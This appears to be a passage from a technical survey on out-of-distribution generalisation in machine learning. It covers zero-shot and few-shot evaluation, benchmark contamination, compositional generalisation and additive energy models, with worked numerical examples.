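Lampert and colleagues assembled the best-known dataset for this problem, Animals with Attributes (AwA), which has about 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, described by 85 attributes. The usual split has 40 classes for training and 10 for testing. Another standard dataset, CUB, has 11,788 images of 200 kinds of bird, described by 312 attributes such as the colour of the crown. The usual split keeps 50 kinds for testing. CUB is harder in one respect because its classes look much more alike.

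For years, many of the supposedly unseen test classes had appeared in pretraining, because researchers usually described each image by features from a network pretrained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) found in *Zero-Shot Learning* that these 1,000 classes included six of the ten AwA test classes, among them leopard and giant panda. They also included seven of the twelve test classes in the smaller aPY dataset, among them zebra.

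Xian and colleagues made new splits without the overlap and tested 13 methods on them. On AwA, the accuracy of direct attribute prediction fell from 57.1% to 44.1%. The method that had ranked first on the old split fell from 80.6% to 53.0% and ranked ninth on the new one. Results on CUB barely changed, since only one of its 50 test classes had overlapped. All the methods had done better on the overlapping classes than on the others, which suggests that the overlap explains a good part of the drop on AwA, though the new test classes may also be harder. The new splits also needed a correction, but Xian and colleagues report that it made no significant difference to performance.

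Some published scores had other problems. On SUN, a dataset of scenes, some researchers tested on 10 classes instead of the 72 in the standard split. One method scored 74.5% on the easier test and 54.5% on the standard one. Another problem is choosing a method's settings by its accuracy on the test classes, which breaks the zero-shot assumption because the labels of those classes then influence the model.

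Zero-shot evaluations vary in how strictly they withhold a class. In the transductive setting, which researchers still call zero-shot, a model may train on unlabelled pictures of the unseen classes. Xian and colleagues compared two versions of one method on the old AwA split, and the version trained with these pictures scored 94.9%, against 80.4% without them.

Scores also depend heavily on the number of candidate classes and the quality of their descriptions. Le Cacheux and colleagues reported that good methods in mid-2020 were about 71% accurate on a newer version of AwA, 64% on CUB and 14% on 500 unseen ImageNet classes. ImageNet has no attribute lists, so researchers usually describe its classes with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from how people use each class name in text.

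### When seen and unseen classes compete

In the tests above, the model chooses only among the unseen classes, so it could mistake a zebra for a donkey but not for a horse, which is a seen class. In practice, we rarely know beforehand that a picture belongs to an unseen class. In *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) therefore argue for generalised zero-shot testing, in which pictures can come from any class and every class is a possible answer.

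Adding the training classes as candidates greatly reduces some methods' accuracy on unseen classes. On the corrected AwA split, direct attribute prediction correctly classifies 44.1% of unseen-class pictures when only the unseen classes are candidates, but 0.0% when the 40 training classes are candidates too. It still correctly classifies 88.7% of new pictures of the training classes. Le Cacheux and colleagues describe the typical mistake as treating zebras as "weird" horses. One likely reason is that no horse-shaped animal in training had stripes, so the stripe detector gives too low a probability of stripes for a zebra.

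Overall accuracy can hide this failure. If 80% of the classes are seen, a model that is perfect on those and always wrong on the others has an average accuracy per class of 80%. Xian and colleagues therefore use the harmonic mean of the two accuracies,

H = 2 × A_seen × A_unseen / (A_seen + A_unseen).

A model with 80% accuracy on seen classes and 20% on unseen ones has a harmonic mean of H = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 32%, well below the ordinary mean of 50%. If either accuracy is zero, so is H. A method called ALE had the best harmonic mean on the corrected AwA split, 27.5%, with 76.1% accuracy on seen classes and 16.8% on unseen ones.

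As a remedy, Chao and colleagues propose subtracting a constant γ from the score of every seen class. Suppose a picture of a zebra scores 0.50 for the seen class "horse" and 0.40 for the unseen class "zebra". With γ = 0.2, the horse score drops to 0.30 and the answer becomes correct. But a picture of a horse that scores 0.60 for "horse" and 0.45 for "zebra" is now misclassified, because its horse score drops to 0.40. Raising γ therefore trades accuracy on seen classes for accuracy on unseen ones. Le Cacheux and colleagues report that a well-chosen γ reduces accuracy on the seen classes only slightly and improves it a lot on the unseen ones.

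### How CLIP and GPT-3 changed the meaning

ALE learns a matching score between the features of an image and the attributes of a class, instead of training one detector per attribute. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, works similarly but uses ordinary text in place of attributes. One network converts each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Pretraining on captioned images from the web adjusts both networks until each image's list is close to that of its own caption. To classify an image of an animal, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a zebra", and chooses the caption whose list is closest to the image's.

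*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, notes that zero-shot learning in computer vision usually means "generalizing to unseen object categories". The paper uses the term more broadly, for "generalization to unseen datasets". CLIP was not trained on the labelled examples of the dataset being tested, but the web, the source of its training data, contains many captioned pictures of zebras, so the zebra could be a familiar class. (A later section covers how often such "zero-shot" concepts occur in pretraining data.) The paper observes that, for some datasets, zero-shot accuracy measures robustness to distribution shift more than the ability to do a new task.

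In work on language models, "zero-shot" and "few-shot" describe how many demonstrations the prompt contains. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tests the model without changing its parameters and gives it the task and any examples only as text. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit in the model's context window, typically between 10 and 100. For example, a user could ask for the French word for "cheese" with no examples (zero-shot), or after listing several English words with their French translations (few-shot).

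For GPT-3, "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples, whereas the 2009 definition concerned what was missing from the training data. Neither prompt shows how much French was in GPT-3's pretraining data, and a zero-shot prompt can contain a test question that was also in that data. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports that training on large web corpora causes methodological problems for some of its datasets.

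### Few-shot episodes and prototypes

Before large language models, researchers usually tested few-shot learning with episodes. In an N-way K-shot episode, a model gets K labelled examples of each of N classes and then classifies new images from those classes. The labelled examples are called the "support set", a term unrelated to the support of a distribution. These classes do not appear in the earlier training, which often consists of many similar episodes with other classes. Researchers draw the classes and images for each test episode at random, so they report the average score over many episodes.

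Prototypical networks, which Jake Snell and colleagues proposed in 2017, are a simple method for this. A trained network f converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the prototype of class k is the average over its labelled examples,

c_k = (1/K) × [f(x₁) + … + f(x_K)].

A new picture gets the label of the nearest prototype. Take a 5-way 1-shot episode with okapis, tapirs, lemurs, ibises and newts, and suppose that f returns only two numbers per picture. The five labelled pictures land at

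okapi (1, 5), tapir (2, 0), lemur (5, 4), ibis (8, 7), newt (7, 1),

and a new picture lands at (2, 4). The squared distance to the okapi is (2 − 1)² + (4 − 5)² = 2. The distances to the others are 16, 9, 45 and 34, so the answer is "okapi". Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

With K = 1, each prototype is a single picture, and an unusual picture makes a poor prototype. If the labelled okapi has its back to the camera and its picture is mapped to (6, 6), the squared distance to the new picture is 20, and the answer changes to "lemur". With five okapi pictures, four at (1, 5) and one at (6, 6), the prototype is (2, 5.2) and the squared distance is 1.44. In general, the expected squared error of a prototype falls in proportion to 1/K.

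More examples only improve the estimate of the prototype's position. If f was trained on photographs of animals and the new classes are kinds of tumour in medical scans, f may map all the scans to nearby points, because it was never trained to separate them. Averaging the points for a hundred scans of one kind of tumour would then locate its prototype very precisely, but the prototype would still be useless for classification.

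The standard datasets differ in how far the new classes are from the old ones. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people, so a new class is another handwritten character. MiniImageNet has 100 ImageNet classes with 600 pictures each, usually split into 64 for training, 16 for choosing settings and 20 for testing, so the new classes are the same kind of photograph from the same collection. Meta-Dataset, which Eleni Triantafillou and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines ten image datasets, including Omniglot and CUB, and reserves two of them, traffic signs and a collection of everyday scenes, entirely for testing. A 5-way 5-shot test on unfamiliar traffic signs therefore involves a larger shift than a 5-way 5-shot test on miniImageNet.

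### Weight updates and in-context learning

A model can use a handful of examples in several ways. Fine-tuning on them can produce a lasting improvement, but a network with millions of parameters can easily fit five examples perfectly without learning anything general. A prototypical network keeps its parameters fixed and averages the embeddings of each class's examples. In-context learning, used in GPT-3's few-shot tests, places worked examples in the prompt, and their effect ends with that prompt.

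The examples in a few-shot prompt sometimes mainly identify a task that the model can already do, rather than teaching it a new one. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones and found that performance on a range of classification tasks barely fell. The examples still showed the possible labels, the format and the kind of text involved. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues found that the largest models followed deliberately reversed labels. Larger models can therefore pick up a rule that contradicts what they learned in pretraining, although reversing two familiar labels is a small change to a familiar task.

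### In-context learning on unfamiliar tasks

Researchers can't easily tell which tasks are unfamiliar to a model trained on web data, so some train small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on artificial tasks. A prompt might contain the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and then the number 5, with 15 as the right answer. The researchers then know every kind of function that occurred in training.

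In *When Can In-Context Learning Generalize Out of Task Distribution?* (2025), Chase Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions whose coefficients pointed in a limited range of directions. When the range was narrow, the models could learn new functions in context only from that range. When it was wide enough, they also learned functions whose coefficients pointed outside it. In-context learning can therefore extend beyond the training tasks if those tasks are diverse enough.

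Qixun Wang and colleagues, in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (2025), found that in-context learning was limited when new tasks involved a different type of function from those in pretraining. Their transformers behaved roughly as if they were choosing the function from the pretraining family that best fitted the examples. For example, if a model can fit only straight lines and gets examples of y = x² at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best line is y = 3x − 1, which gives 17 at x = 6 instead of 36. More examples would change the line but not turn it into a curve.

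The two results are compatible, because Goddard and colleagues' new functions were mostly of the same type as the old ones. Their implications for large language models are less clear, because pretraining covers such a wide variety of tasks that few real tasks are clearly absent from it.

Translation to and from Kalamang is one of the better candidates for a task that is new to a language model, because the language has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested language models on it with and without a Kalamang grammar book in the prompt, and the models translated much better with the book. Seth Aycock and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all of the improvement came from the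 examples. A small translation model fine-tuned on the same kind of data did about as well as the language model with the book. In-context learning therefore did work on a language that was new to the model, but mostly through examples. These experiments used models that are now old, and current ones may make better use of a grammar's explanations.

Puzzle tests such as ARC-AGI, which a later section covers, also combine few examples with rules that their designers intended to be new.

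### What the number of shots leaves out

The word "shot" refers to the number of examples supplied for a task, which can vary independently of how far the task is from the training data. Translating "cheese" into French from an instruction alone is zero-shot, even though the answer appears many times on the web. Translating Kalamang with hundreds of example sentences uses too many examples to count as few-shot, but the task is much further from what the model was trained on.

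Few-shot learning need not involve any distribution shift. If someone trains a classifier from scratch on five photographs of cats and five of dogs, and tests it on more photographs from the same source, the i.i.d. assumption holds. The classifier may do badly, but only because ten pictures are too few. Conversely, a model trained on a million labelled photographs still faces a shift if it is tested on sketches.

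Under the original definition of zero-shot learning, the test classes have probability zero in training and positive probability in the test. The two distributions must therefore differ, so every such test is out of distribution. This holds only if "training" includes pretraining, a condition that the old AwA split violated. For a web-trained model, a zero-shot score is evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation only when accompanied by evidence about the pretraining data.

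## Compositional generalisation, and how the four notions overlap

A model generalises compositionally when it correctly handles new combinations of parts it has already learned. The cat and dog classifier needs this ability to classify the sketch of a dog, because its training set contained dogs and sketches but no sketches of dogs. People do this all the time in language. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki et al., 2025) gives the example of a blue elephant riding a bicycle on the Moon, which anyone can imagine although nobody has seen it.

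A model that learns parts instead of whole combinations could need far less data. If pictures vary in ten attributes and each attribute has five possible values, there are 50 values but 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) combinations. Five thousand pictures could show each value about a thousand times and still miss more than 99.9% of the combinations.

### Known parts, missing combinations

Mahajan and colleagues describe each input x by a list of attributes z = (z₁, …, z_m), such as the animal and the medium. The training distribution is p(x, z) and the test distribution is q(x, z). Z^train is the set of attribute combinations with non-zero probability in training, Z^test is the same set for the test, and Z_i^train contains the values that attribute i takes in training. Every combination that one can build from those values belongs to

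Z^× = Z₁^train × Z₂^train × … × Z_m^train,

whether or not it occurred in training. A compositional shift meets two conditions:

p(x | z) = q(x | z) for every z in Z^×,

Z^test lies inside Z^× but not inside Z^train.

For the cat and dog classifier, the animals are cat and dog and the media are photograph and sketch, so Z^× has four members. Z^train contains all of them except the dog sketch. An oil painting of a dog and any picture of a zebra are outside Z^× because the training data had no oil paintings or zebras.

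The condition on p(x | z) requires the attributes to produce pictures in the same way in training and in the test. Suppose the training sketches were careful pencil drawings and the test sketches are ten-second doodles. Both count as sketches, but a model might fail on the doodles even when they show cats, so if it failed on doodles of dogs, we couldn't tell whether the new combination was the cause. We can't confirm the condition for the missing combinations from the training data, which has no pictures of them, so it remains an assumption about the process that makes the pictures.

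A missing combination is a harder problem than a rare one. The Waterbirds dataset shows waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. It normally contains all four combinations, though some are rare, so a practitioner can give the rare ones more weight. Mahajan and colleagues remove waterbirds on land from the training data altogether, which leaves no examples of that combination to reweight. They also point out that a model trained in the ordinary way to predict the bird and the background together learns to give the missing pair a probability of zero. Ordinary training rewards this prediction because it matches the training data, but the test data include the missing pair.

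The two conditions define the shift but don't guarantee that a learner can handle it. Dog sketches have probability zero in training, so the earlier argument about oil paintings applies to them too, and a learner needs a further assumption. The next section covers assumptions under which the known parts determine the missing combination.

### From attributes to sentences

A list of attributes works for pictures with a fixed set of properties, but sentences also have structure. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn considered representing "John loves Mary" as a set of features, {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. This works for one clause, but "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same set as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because nothing in the set links each verb to its own agent and patient.

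Definitions for language therefore include the rules of combination. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, treat each type of expression as a pair of some primitives and a rule that combines them. Writing P for the set of primitives, R for the rules and C for the types, they require

P_test ⊆ P_train, R_test ⊆ R_train, and C_train ∩ C_test = ∅.

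In their example, a model translates commands into actions. After training on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", it should translate "jump twice and turn left" as JUMP JUMP LTURN. This definition requires every test combination to be new, which makes it stricter in that respect than Mahajan and colleagues' definition of compositional shift, where the test set may also include some combinations seen in training.

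### Systematicity, productivity and substitutivity

Fodor and Pylyshyn call linguistic ability systematic because the ability to understand some sentences is tied to the ability to understand certain others. A native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a huge phrase book could know how to say only one of these, because one can learn any line without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that vocabulary does resemble a phrase book, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer". Systematicity therefore means that a learner doesn't have to memorise sentences, though they must still learn the primitives one by one.

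They concluded that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and that the mind is therefore not a connectionist network (then the usual term for a neural network model of the mind), except perhaps as the machinery on which a system of symbols runs. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that this assumes networks lack structured representations, although researchers had tried many times to build them in. The dispute helped make systematicity a standard test for neural networks.

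Productivity is the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences with finite means. People can still follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" as it gets longer, but most can't follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which has only three nouns. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory, while the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland took such sentences as a sign that people's ability is not unlimited. Systematicity avoids this dispute because it doesn't require any claim about infinitely many sentences.

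In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) tested networks for systematicity, productivity and other aspects of compositionality, including substitutivity, the principle that replacing a part with a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged. In their artificial task, a network must carry out nested operations on strings of letters. For example, "repeat A B C" becomes A B C A B C, and "append swap F G H , repeat I J" becomes H G F I J I J. To test systematicity, they withheld four pairs of operations from training, such as "swap" directly followed by "repeat", but kept each operation in other contexts. To test productivity, they used longer sequences than in training.

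A transformer trained on this task got 92% of ordinary test sequences completely right, but only 72% of those with withheld pairs and 50% of the longer ones. Two older types of network did worse on all three tests. To test substitutivity, Hupkes and colleagues gave some operations a second name and checked whether swapping the names changed the output. The transformer's outputs matched 98% of the time if both names had been equally common in training, and 90% if one had appeared only in very short sequences. These percentages measure consistency, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies. Hupkes and colleagues present all these results to illustrate their tests, not to make general claims about types of network.

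Fu and Liu found that greater length was also the harder problem for larger, much more recent models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024, on SCAN, a set of navigation commands described in a later section. It got 69% right when the test contained new combinations with "turn left", but 12% when the test required longer sequences of actions than training. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, raised these scores to about 71% and, at best, 23%.

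The two formal definitions treat length differently. A list of four attributes cannot represent a command with five parts, so Mahajan and colleagues' definition excludes length tests. Fu and Liu's definition includes them as long as the model has already seen every word and rule. A claim that a model "generalises compositionally" may therefore refer to new combinations of the usual length, to longer ones, or to both.

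### Two questions that separate the notions

We can compare the dog sketch with the other tests by asking what differs between training and test, and what information the learner gets about the new task. For the zebra test, suppose the training set also included animals such as horses and tigers, but no zebras.

| Test | What differs from training | What the learner gets about the new task | Usual name |
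|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch of a dog | The combination of animal and medium | Nothing, as the task is the same | Compositional generalisation |
| Oil painting of a dog | The medium | Nothing, as the task is the same | Domain generalisation |
| Zebra described in words | The class | A description, such as "striped and hoofed" | Zero-shot |
| Zebra with three labelled examples | The class | Three labelled pictures | Few-shot |

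All four tests are out of distribution relative to the original training set. "Compositional" and "domain" describe what differs between training and test, while "zero-shot" and "few-shot" describe how many examples of the new task the learner gets. One term from each pair can therefore apply to the same test. For example, asking CLIP, which matches images with captions, to recognise a dog sketch from the caption "a sketch of a dog" would be both a compositional and a zero-shot test if it had never trained on one.

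Zero-shot prompts for tasks that are common on the web, such as the earlier one about the French word for "cheese", are harder to classify. Training and test may not differ in any important way, in which case "zero-shot" describes only the prompt.

Neither question is about the amount of training data, so the test on oil paintings is out of distribution even for a classifier trained on ten million photographs. The amount matters only indirectly, because a larger collection is more likely to include some oil paintings, in which case the medium is no longer new.

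A description can also mention attributes the model hasn't learned. Suppose the unseen class is the elephant, its description mentions a trunk, and no training animal had one. A trunk detector would have had no positive examples to learn from. The test is still zero-shot, but it isn't compositional, because one of the primitives is missing. The model may still recognise the elephant if "large" and "grey" are enough to rule out the other candidates, but a description made up only of unknown attributes would be useless. The zebra is different because its stripes appear in training on tigers and its hooves on horses, so describing animals by attributes instead of by name makes it a new combination rather than a new class.

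Finally, the parts may not determine the meaning of the whole. Knowing the words "hot" and "dog" is not enough to work out what "hot dog" means. The phrase can still be a compositional shift as Mahajan and colleagues define it, if both words occurred in training, the pair did not, and the phrase's meaning does not change between training and test. Fu and Liu's definition excludes it, because the ordinary rule for combining an adjective and a noun gives the wrong meaning. Fodor and Pylyshyn give a subtler example in a footnote, where a flag that is red, white and blue does not count as a blue flag.

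A learner can combine parts correctly and still be wrong because the language is irregular. A child who says "goed" has applied the past-tense rule to an irregular verb. Hupkes and colleagues count such errors as evidence that a network has learned the rule. The principle of compositionality is that the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and how they combine. Hupkes and colleagues also note that this principle is empty unless the parts and rules are specified. Any language satisfies it if we treat every sentence as a single part. A fair test therefore has to specify the parts and rules in advance, and either leave out the exceptions or score them separately.

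### Which notions contain, overlap or are independent

Every compositional test is out of distribution, because it includes combinations that had probability zero in training. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) also classifies the problem as out of distribution, and gives the example of a model that learns from blue rectangles and green triangles and then has to recognise blue triangles. Not every out-of-distribution test is compositional, since an oil painting, or even a new mix of photographs and sketches, is out of distribution without being a new combination of known parts.

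Domain generalisation is also a kind of out-of-distribution generalisation. Whether a picture tests domain or compositional generalisation can depend on how we describe the data. Under any one description, it cannot test both, because its medium either occurred in training or did not. Suppose a training set has colour photographs, black-and-white photographs and pencil sketches, and the test set has crayon drawings. If "medium" is a single attribute, crayon is a new domain, so the drawings test domain generalisation. If we describe each picture by whether it is drawn and whether it is in colour, a crayon drawing is a new combination of two familiar values, so the drawings test compositional generalisation.

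Zero-shot recognition in the original sense always involves a distribution shift. It overlaps with compositional generalisation. Recognising the zebra is an example of both, while recognising the elephant with the unknown trunk is only zero-shot. Recognising the dog sketch is compositional. It is not zero-shot if the label is "dog", because the classifier was trained on labelled dogs, but it is if the label is the pair "dog sketch". "Compositional zero-shot learning" refers to tasks with pair labels like this. For example, a model might have to recognise a sliced apple after training on peeled apples and other sliced things.

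Zero-shot prompting and few-shot learning, by contrast, can occur with or without distribution shift. Few-shot learning is compatible with compositional generalisation only if the few examples of the new combination are not counted as training data. For instance, three labelled sketches of dogs would make classifying another dog sketch a few-shot test, but counting them as training data would mean that the combination of dog and sketch was no longer missing from training.

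One benchmark combines several of these difficulties. Hu and Wang (2024), in *A Dynamic Learning Method towards Realistic Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, argue that real pictures may contain new concepts, new combinations and new styles at the same time. To build the benchmark, they corrected many wrong labels in MIT-States, a collection of about 54,000 images labelled with pairs such as "rusty wire", and used image generators to convert the pictures into other styles. Their test images fall into six groups, because the style is either seen or unseen in training, and the pair is either a seen pair, a new pair of seen concepts, or a pair with at least one unseen concept. In their most extreme example, a model trained on a cartoon of a yellow building and a photograph of a grey keyboard has to recognise a wooden chair in a work of art.

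The overall score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies in the six groups, so a model can't score well if it does badly on one group. The separate accuracies are more informative because they show whether a model failed on new styles, new pairs or new concepts. The styles come from generators, and a model may respond differently to real paintings.

### CLIP and the sketches it has never seen

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, ask almost exactly the question about the dog sketch, but for CLIP instead of a simple classifier. They couldn't test this on OpenAI's CLIP, because its web data probably contain plenty of dog sketches, so they trained their own CLIP models on data whose styles and classes they controlled.

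They started with a large set of captioned photographs and added pictures from DomainNet, which covers 345 classes in several styles, including clip art, paintings and sketches. They chose 15 classes, among them lion, pizza and saxophone, and always tested on sketches of those 15, with all 345 class names as possible answers. The photographs in training included all the classes. Only the other training pictures changed:

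| Training pictures besides photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the 15 classes |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of the other 330 classes | 19.2% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of the other 330 classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of all 345 classes | 44.3% |

Adding other styles helped a great deal, but adding sketches of 330 other classes did not. The model trained with those sketches faced only new combinations of class and style, which sounds easier than facing a new domain, yet it scored 28.1%, against 30.1% for the model trained without any sketches. This difference is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, and for clip art the two scores were practically equal. The more reliable finding is that the model stayed well below the upper bound of 44.3% even when it had seen both the class and the style in training.

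Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. Every sketch in training belonged to one of the 330 classes, so the model could learn that a sketch is never a lion, a pizza or a saxophone. That rule holds for every training picture but fails on every test picture. Similarly, the cat and dog classifier could learn that every sketch is a cat.

To check this, Kempf and colleagues replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with sketches of classes that were not among the 345 possible answers. The model could still learn what sketches look like, but associating sketches with those classes could no longer lead it to a wrong answer in the test. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, closing a little over half of the gap to the upper bound. The new sketches came from a different collection, which could explain part of the gain. When they mixed the two kinds of sketches in different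 proportions, however, accuracy rose fairly steadily as they removed classes that were possible answers. An ordinary classifier without captions showed the same pattern, rising from 22.2% to 30.1%.

The repair shows that the model could combine a familiar class with a familiar style better than its first score suggested, but it is not a general way to get that performance. It requires knowing the possible answers before training, and Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible when users can ask CLIP about anything.

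Quickdraw, a collection of very simple doodles, was much harder. A model trained on many styles recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from the 15 classes it had seen only in photographs and other styles. It could hardly combine what it had learned about doodles with what it had learned about those classes. Kempf and colleagues found that the network processed doodles more separately than other pictures, with fewer shared features in its intermediate layers. They suggest that combination requires shared processing, but their evidence is a correlation, since they did not change the amount of sharing and measure the effect.

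The order reversed with CC12M, a larger photograph collection of about ten million captioned images. The model without added sketches scored 51.2%, and the one with sketches of other classes scored 51.7%. Kempf and colleagues attribute the reversal to contamination, because CC12M already contains many sketches. The first model had therefore seen sketches in training, and neither score measures performance under the intended training conditions.

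When they put missing sketches back, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added and reached the upper bound only when all of them were restored. A few labelled examples would therefore have closed little of the gap.

### Grading the distance from training

The last study puts the differences between training and test on a scale. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, examine chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. (This Zhao did not write the monograph on deep learning.) Their models learn two operations on short strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. The prompt contains a string and two operations, and the model has to write the intermediate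 string and then the answer. Given APPL, F1 and then F2, it should write NCCY and then CCYN.

The tests have four levels of difficulty. In-distribution tests use the same pairs of operations as training, and the models got every step right in 100% of cases. Compositional tests use a new pair whose operations both occurred in training, such as F2 F2 after training on F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1, and the success rate was 0.01%. Partly out-of-distribution tests include a new operation, such as F1 F2 after training on F1 F1 alone. Fully out-of-distribution tests contain only new operations, such as F2 F2 after training on F1 F1. The success rate was 0% on both kinds of out-of-distribution test.

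The two results of zero are uninformative because F2 never appeared in training, so the models had no way to learn what it does. A person without that information couldn't know either. Only the compositional test measures whether the models can recombine what they learned.

That result has the same structure as the dog sketch, with three of four combinations in training and the fourth in the test. It also allows the same kind of shortcut. If the missing pair is F1 F1, then every training example that starts with F1 continues with F2. The models always got the intermediate string right but almost never the answer, as we would expect if they applied F1 correctly and then applied F2, as in training. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that the models copied the most similar pair from training. With only two operations, little in the training data favoured treating the second operation as independent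 of the first. Adding a third operation, which reverses the string, raised the score for complete solutions in similar tests to only 7% to 9%.

Scoring the intermediate steps was important because the final answers alone could make generalisation look perfect when it wasn't. F1 and F2 give the same final result in either order, so models trained only on F1 F2 and tested on F2 F1 got 100% of the answers right but 0% of the intermediate steps.

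Zhao and colleagues also give a bound on the test error. It adds to the training error a term proportional to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of examples. This distance is 0 for the in-distribution test. For each of the other three it is 1, the maximum, because the test contains only pairs that never occurred in training. The bound then allows any error at all, so it cannot explain why one level should be harder than another. Their separate novelty score does distinguish the levels. If all the letters are familiar, the score is

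β × (number of new operations) + γ × (1 if the whole sequence is new, otherwise 0),

which gives 0, γ, β + γ and 2β + γ for the four examples. The weights β and γ are positive numbers that somebody has to choose, so the score ranks these tests without measuring how hard they are.

Zhao and colleagues mostly tested small models. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch, and found similar failures across these sizes. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the task. On the compositional test, Llama 3 8B got 8.52% right and Qwen3 14B got 0.01%. Both models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and fine-tuning on a few fixed pairs may itself have taught them the shortcut. The results are good evidence that narrow training data can produce this failure, but weak evidence about models trained on a wide variety of tasks.

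The failure was also easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues found that a model learned quickly when the missing kind of example made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. CLIP, by contrast, needed all of the missing sketches to reach its upper bound. One likely reason is that a few examples can reveal a fixed rule for letters, whereas sketches of lions differ from one another in many ways.

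## When known parts determine unseen combinations

No learner can guarantee low error on inputs that never occur in training unless something constrains the labels of those inputs. Compositional structure can provide such a constraint, most simply when the contributions of the parts add together to give the label.

### Three observations that fix a fourth

Suppose a quantity depends on two attributes, a and b, and each makes its own contribution:

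f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b).

We observe f(1, 1) = 5, f(1, 2) = 7 and f(2, 1) = 6, but never the combination (2, 2). Changing b from 1 to 2 adds 2, and changing a from 1 to 2 adds 1, so

f(2, 2) = 6 + 7 − 5 = 8.

Every additive function that fits the three observations gives this answer. The observations don't determine u and v separately, since adding 10 to u and subtracting 10 from v leaves every value of f unchanged, including the predicted one.

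If f also includes an interaction that equals 3 at (2, 2) and zero elsewhere, the observations are still 5, 7 and 6 and the additive prediction is still 8, but the true value is 11. The error equals the interaction's value at (2, 2), which could be any number. As in the earlier argument with two labelling rules, both versions of f fit the training data, and only the assumption of additivity excludes one of them.

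The three observations can't test that assumption, because some additive function fits any three values. A larger grid allows a partial test. Wherever we have observed all four corners of a rectangle, additivity requires

f(a, b) + f(a′, b′) = f(a, b′) + f(a′, b).

Even if every observed rectangle passes, the missing combination could still be an exception.

If the assumption holds, it greatly reduces the data needed. Four attributes with ten values each give 10,000 combinations, but an additive function of them has only 1 + 4 × 9 = 37 free parameters: one baseline value, and nine differences from it for each attribute. We could measure one baseline combination and 36 others that each change a single attribute, then calculate the remaining 9,963. The measurements must include every value of every attribute, because the data can't determine the contribution of a value that never appears.

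Mahajan and colleagues calculate how many randomly drawn combinations are enough to determine an additive function completely. With m attributes of d values each, 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) draws are enough with probability at least 1 − 1/c. For four attributes with ten values each, this comes to about 1,460 draws for a 90% probability. Doubling the number of attributes to eight raises the number of possible combinations to 100 million, but the bound only to about 2,260.

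### Adding energies instead of pixels

A picture of a waterbird on land is not the sum of a picture of a waterbird and a picture of land. Compositional risk minimisation (CRM), the method of Mahajan and colleagues, therefore adds energies instead. The energy E_i(x, z_i) is a number that is low when picture x fits the value z_i of attribute i. In an additive energy distribution, the probability of a picture given its attributes is

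p(x | z) = exp(−[E₁(x, z₁) + … + E_m(x, z_m)]) / N(z),

where N(z) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A bad fit on any one attribute makes the picture improbable, so the formula expresses "and": the picture shows a waterbird and it shows land.

Each energy can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the picture, so the assumption is much weaker than assuming that the pixels add. It still excludes any term that depends jointly on the bird and the background. The assumption would fail if waterbirds on land took up a posture that no bird showed in any other combination of bird and background.

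For a fixed picture, the total energy is an additive function of the attributes, just like f above. In the version of the Waterbirds dataset without waterbirds on land, the other three combinations therefore determine the missing one:

energy(waterbird, land) = energy(waterbird, water) + energy(landbird, land) − energy(landbird, water).

To get the probability distribution for "waterbird, land", we multiply the distributions for "waterbird, water" and "landbird, land", divide by the one for "landbird, water", and rescale. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane. Three groups form equally wide, bell-shaped clouds centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying the last two distributions and dividing by the first gives a cloud centred at (−1, −1), where the missing fourth group lies.

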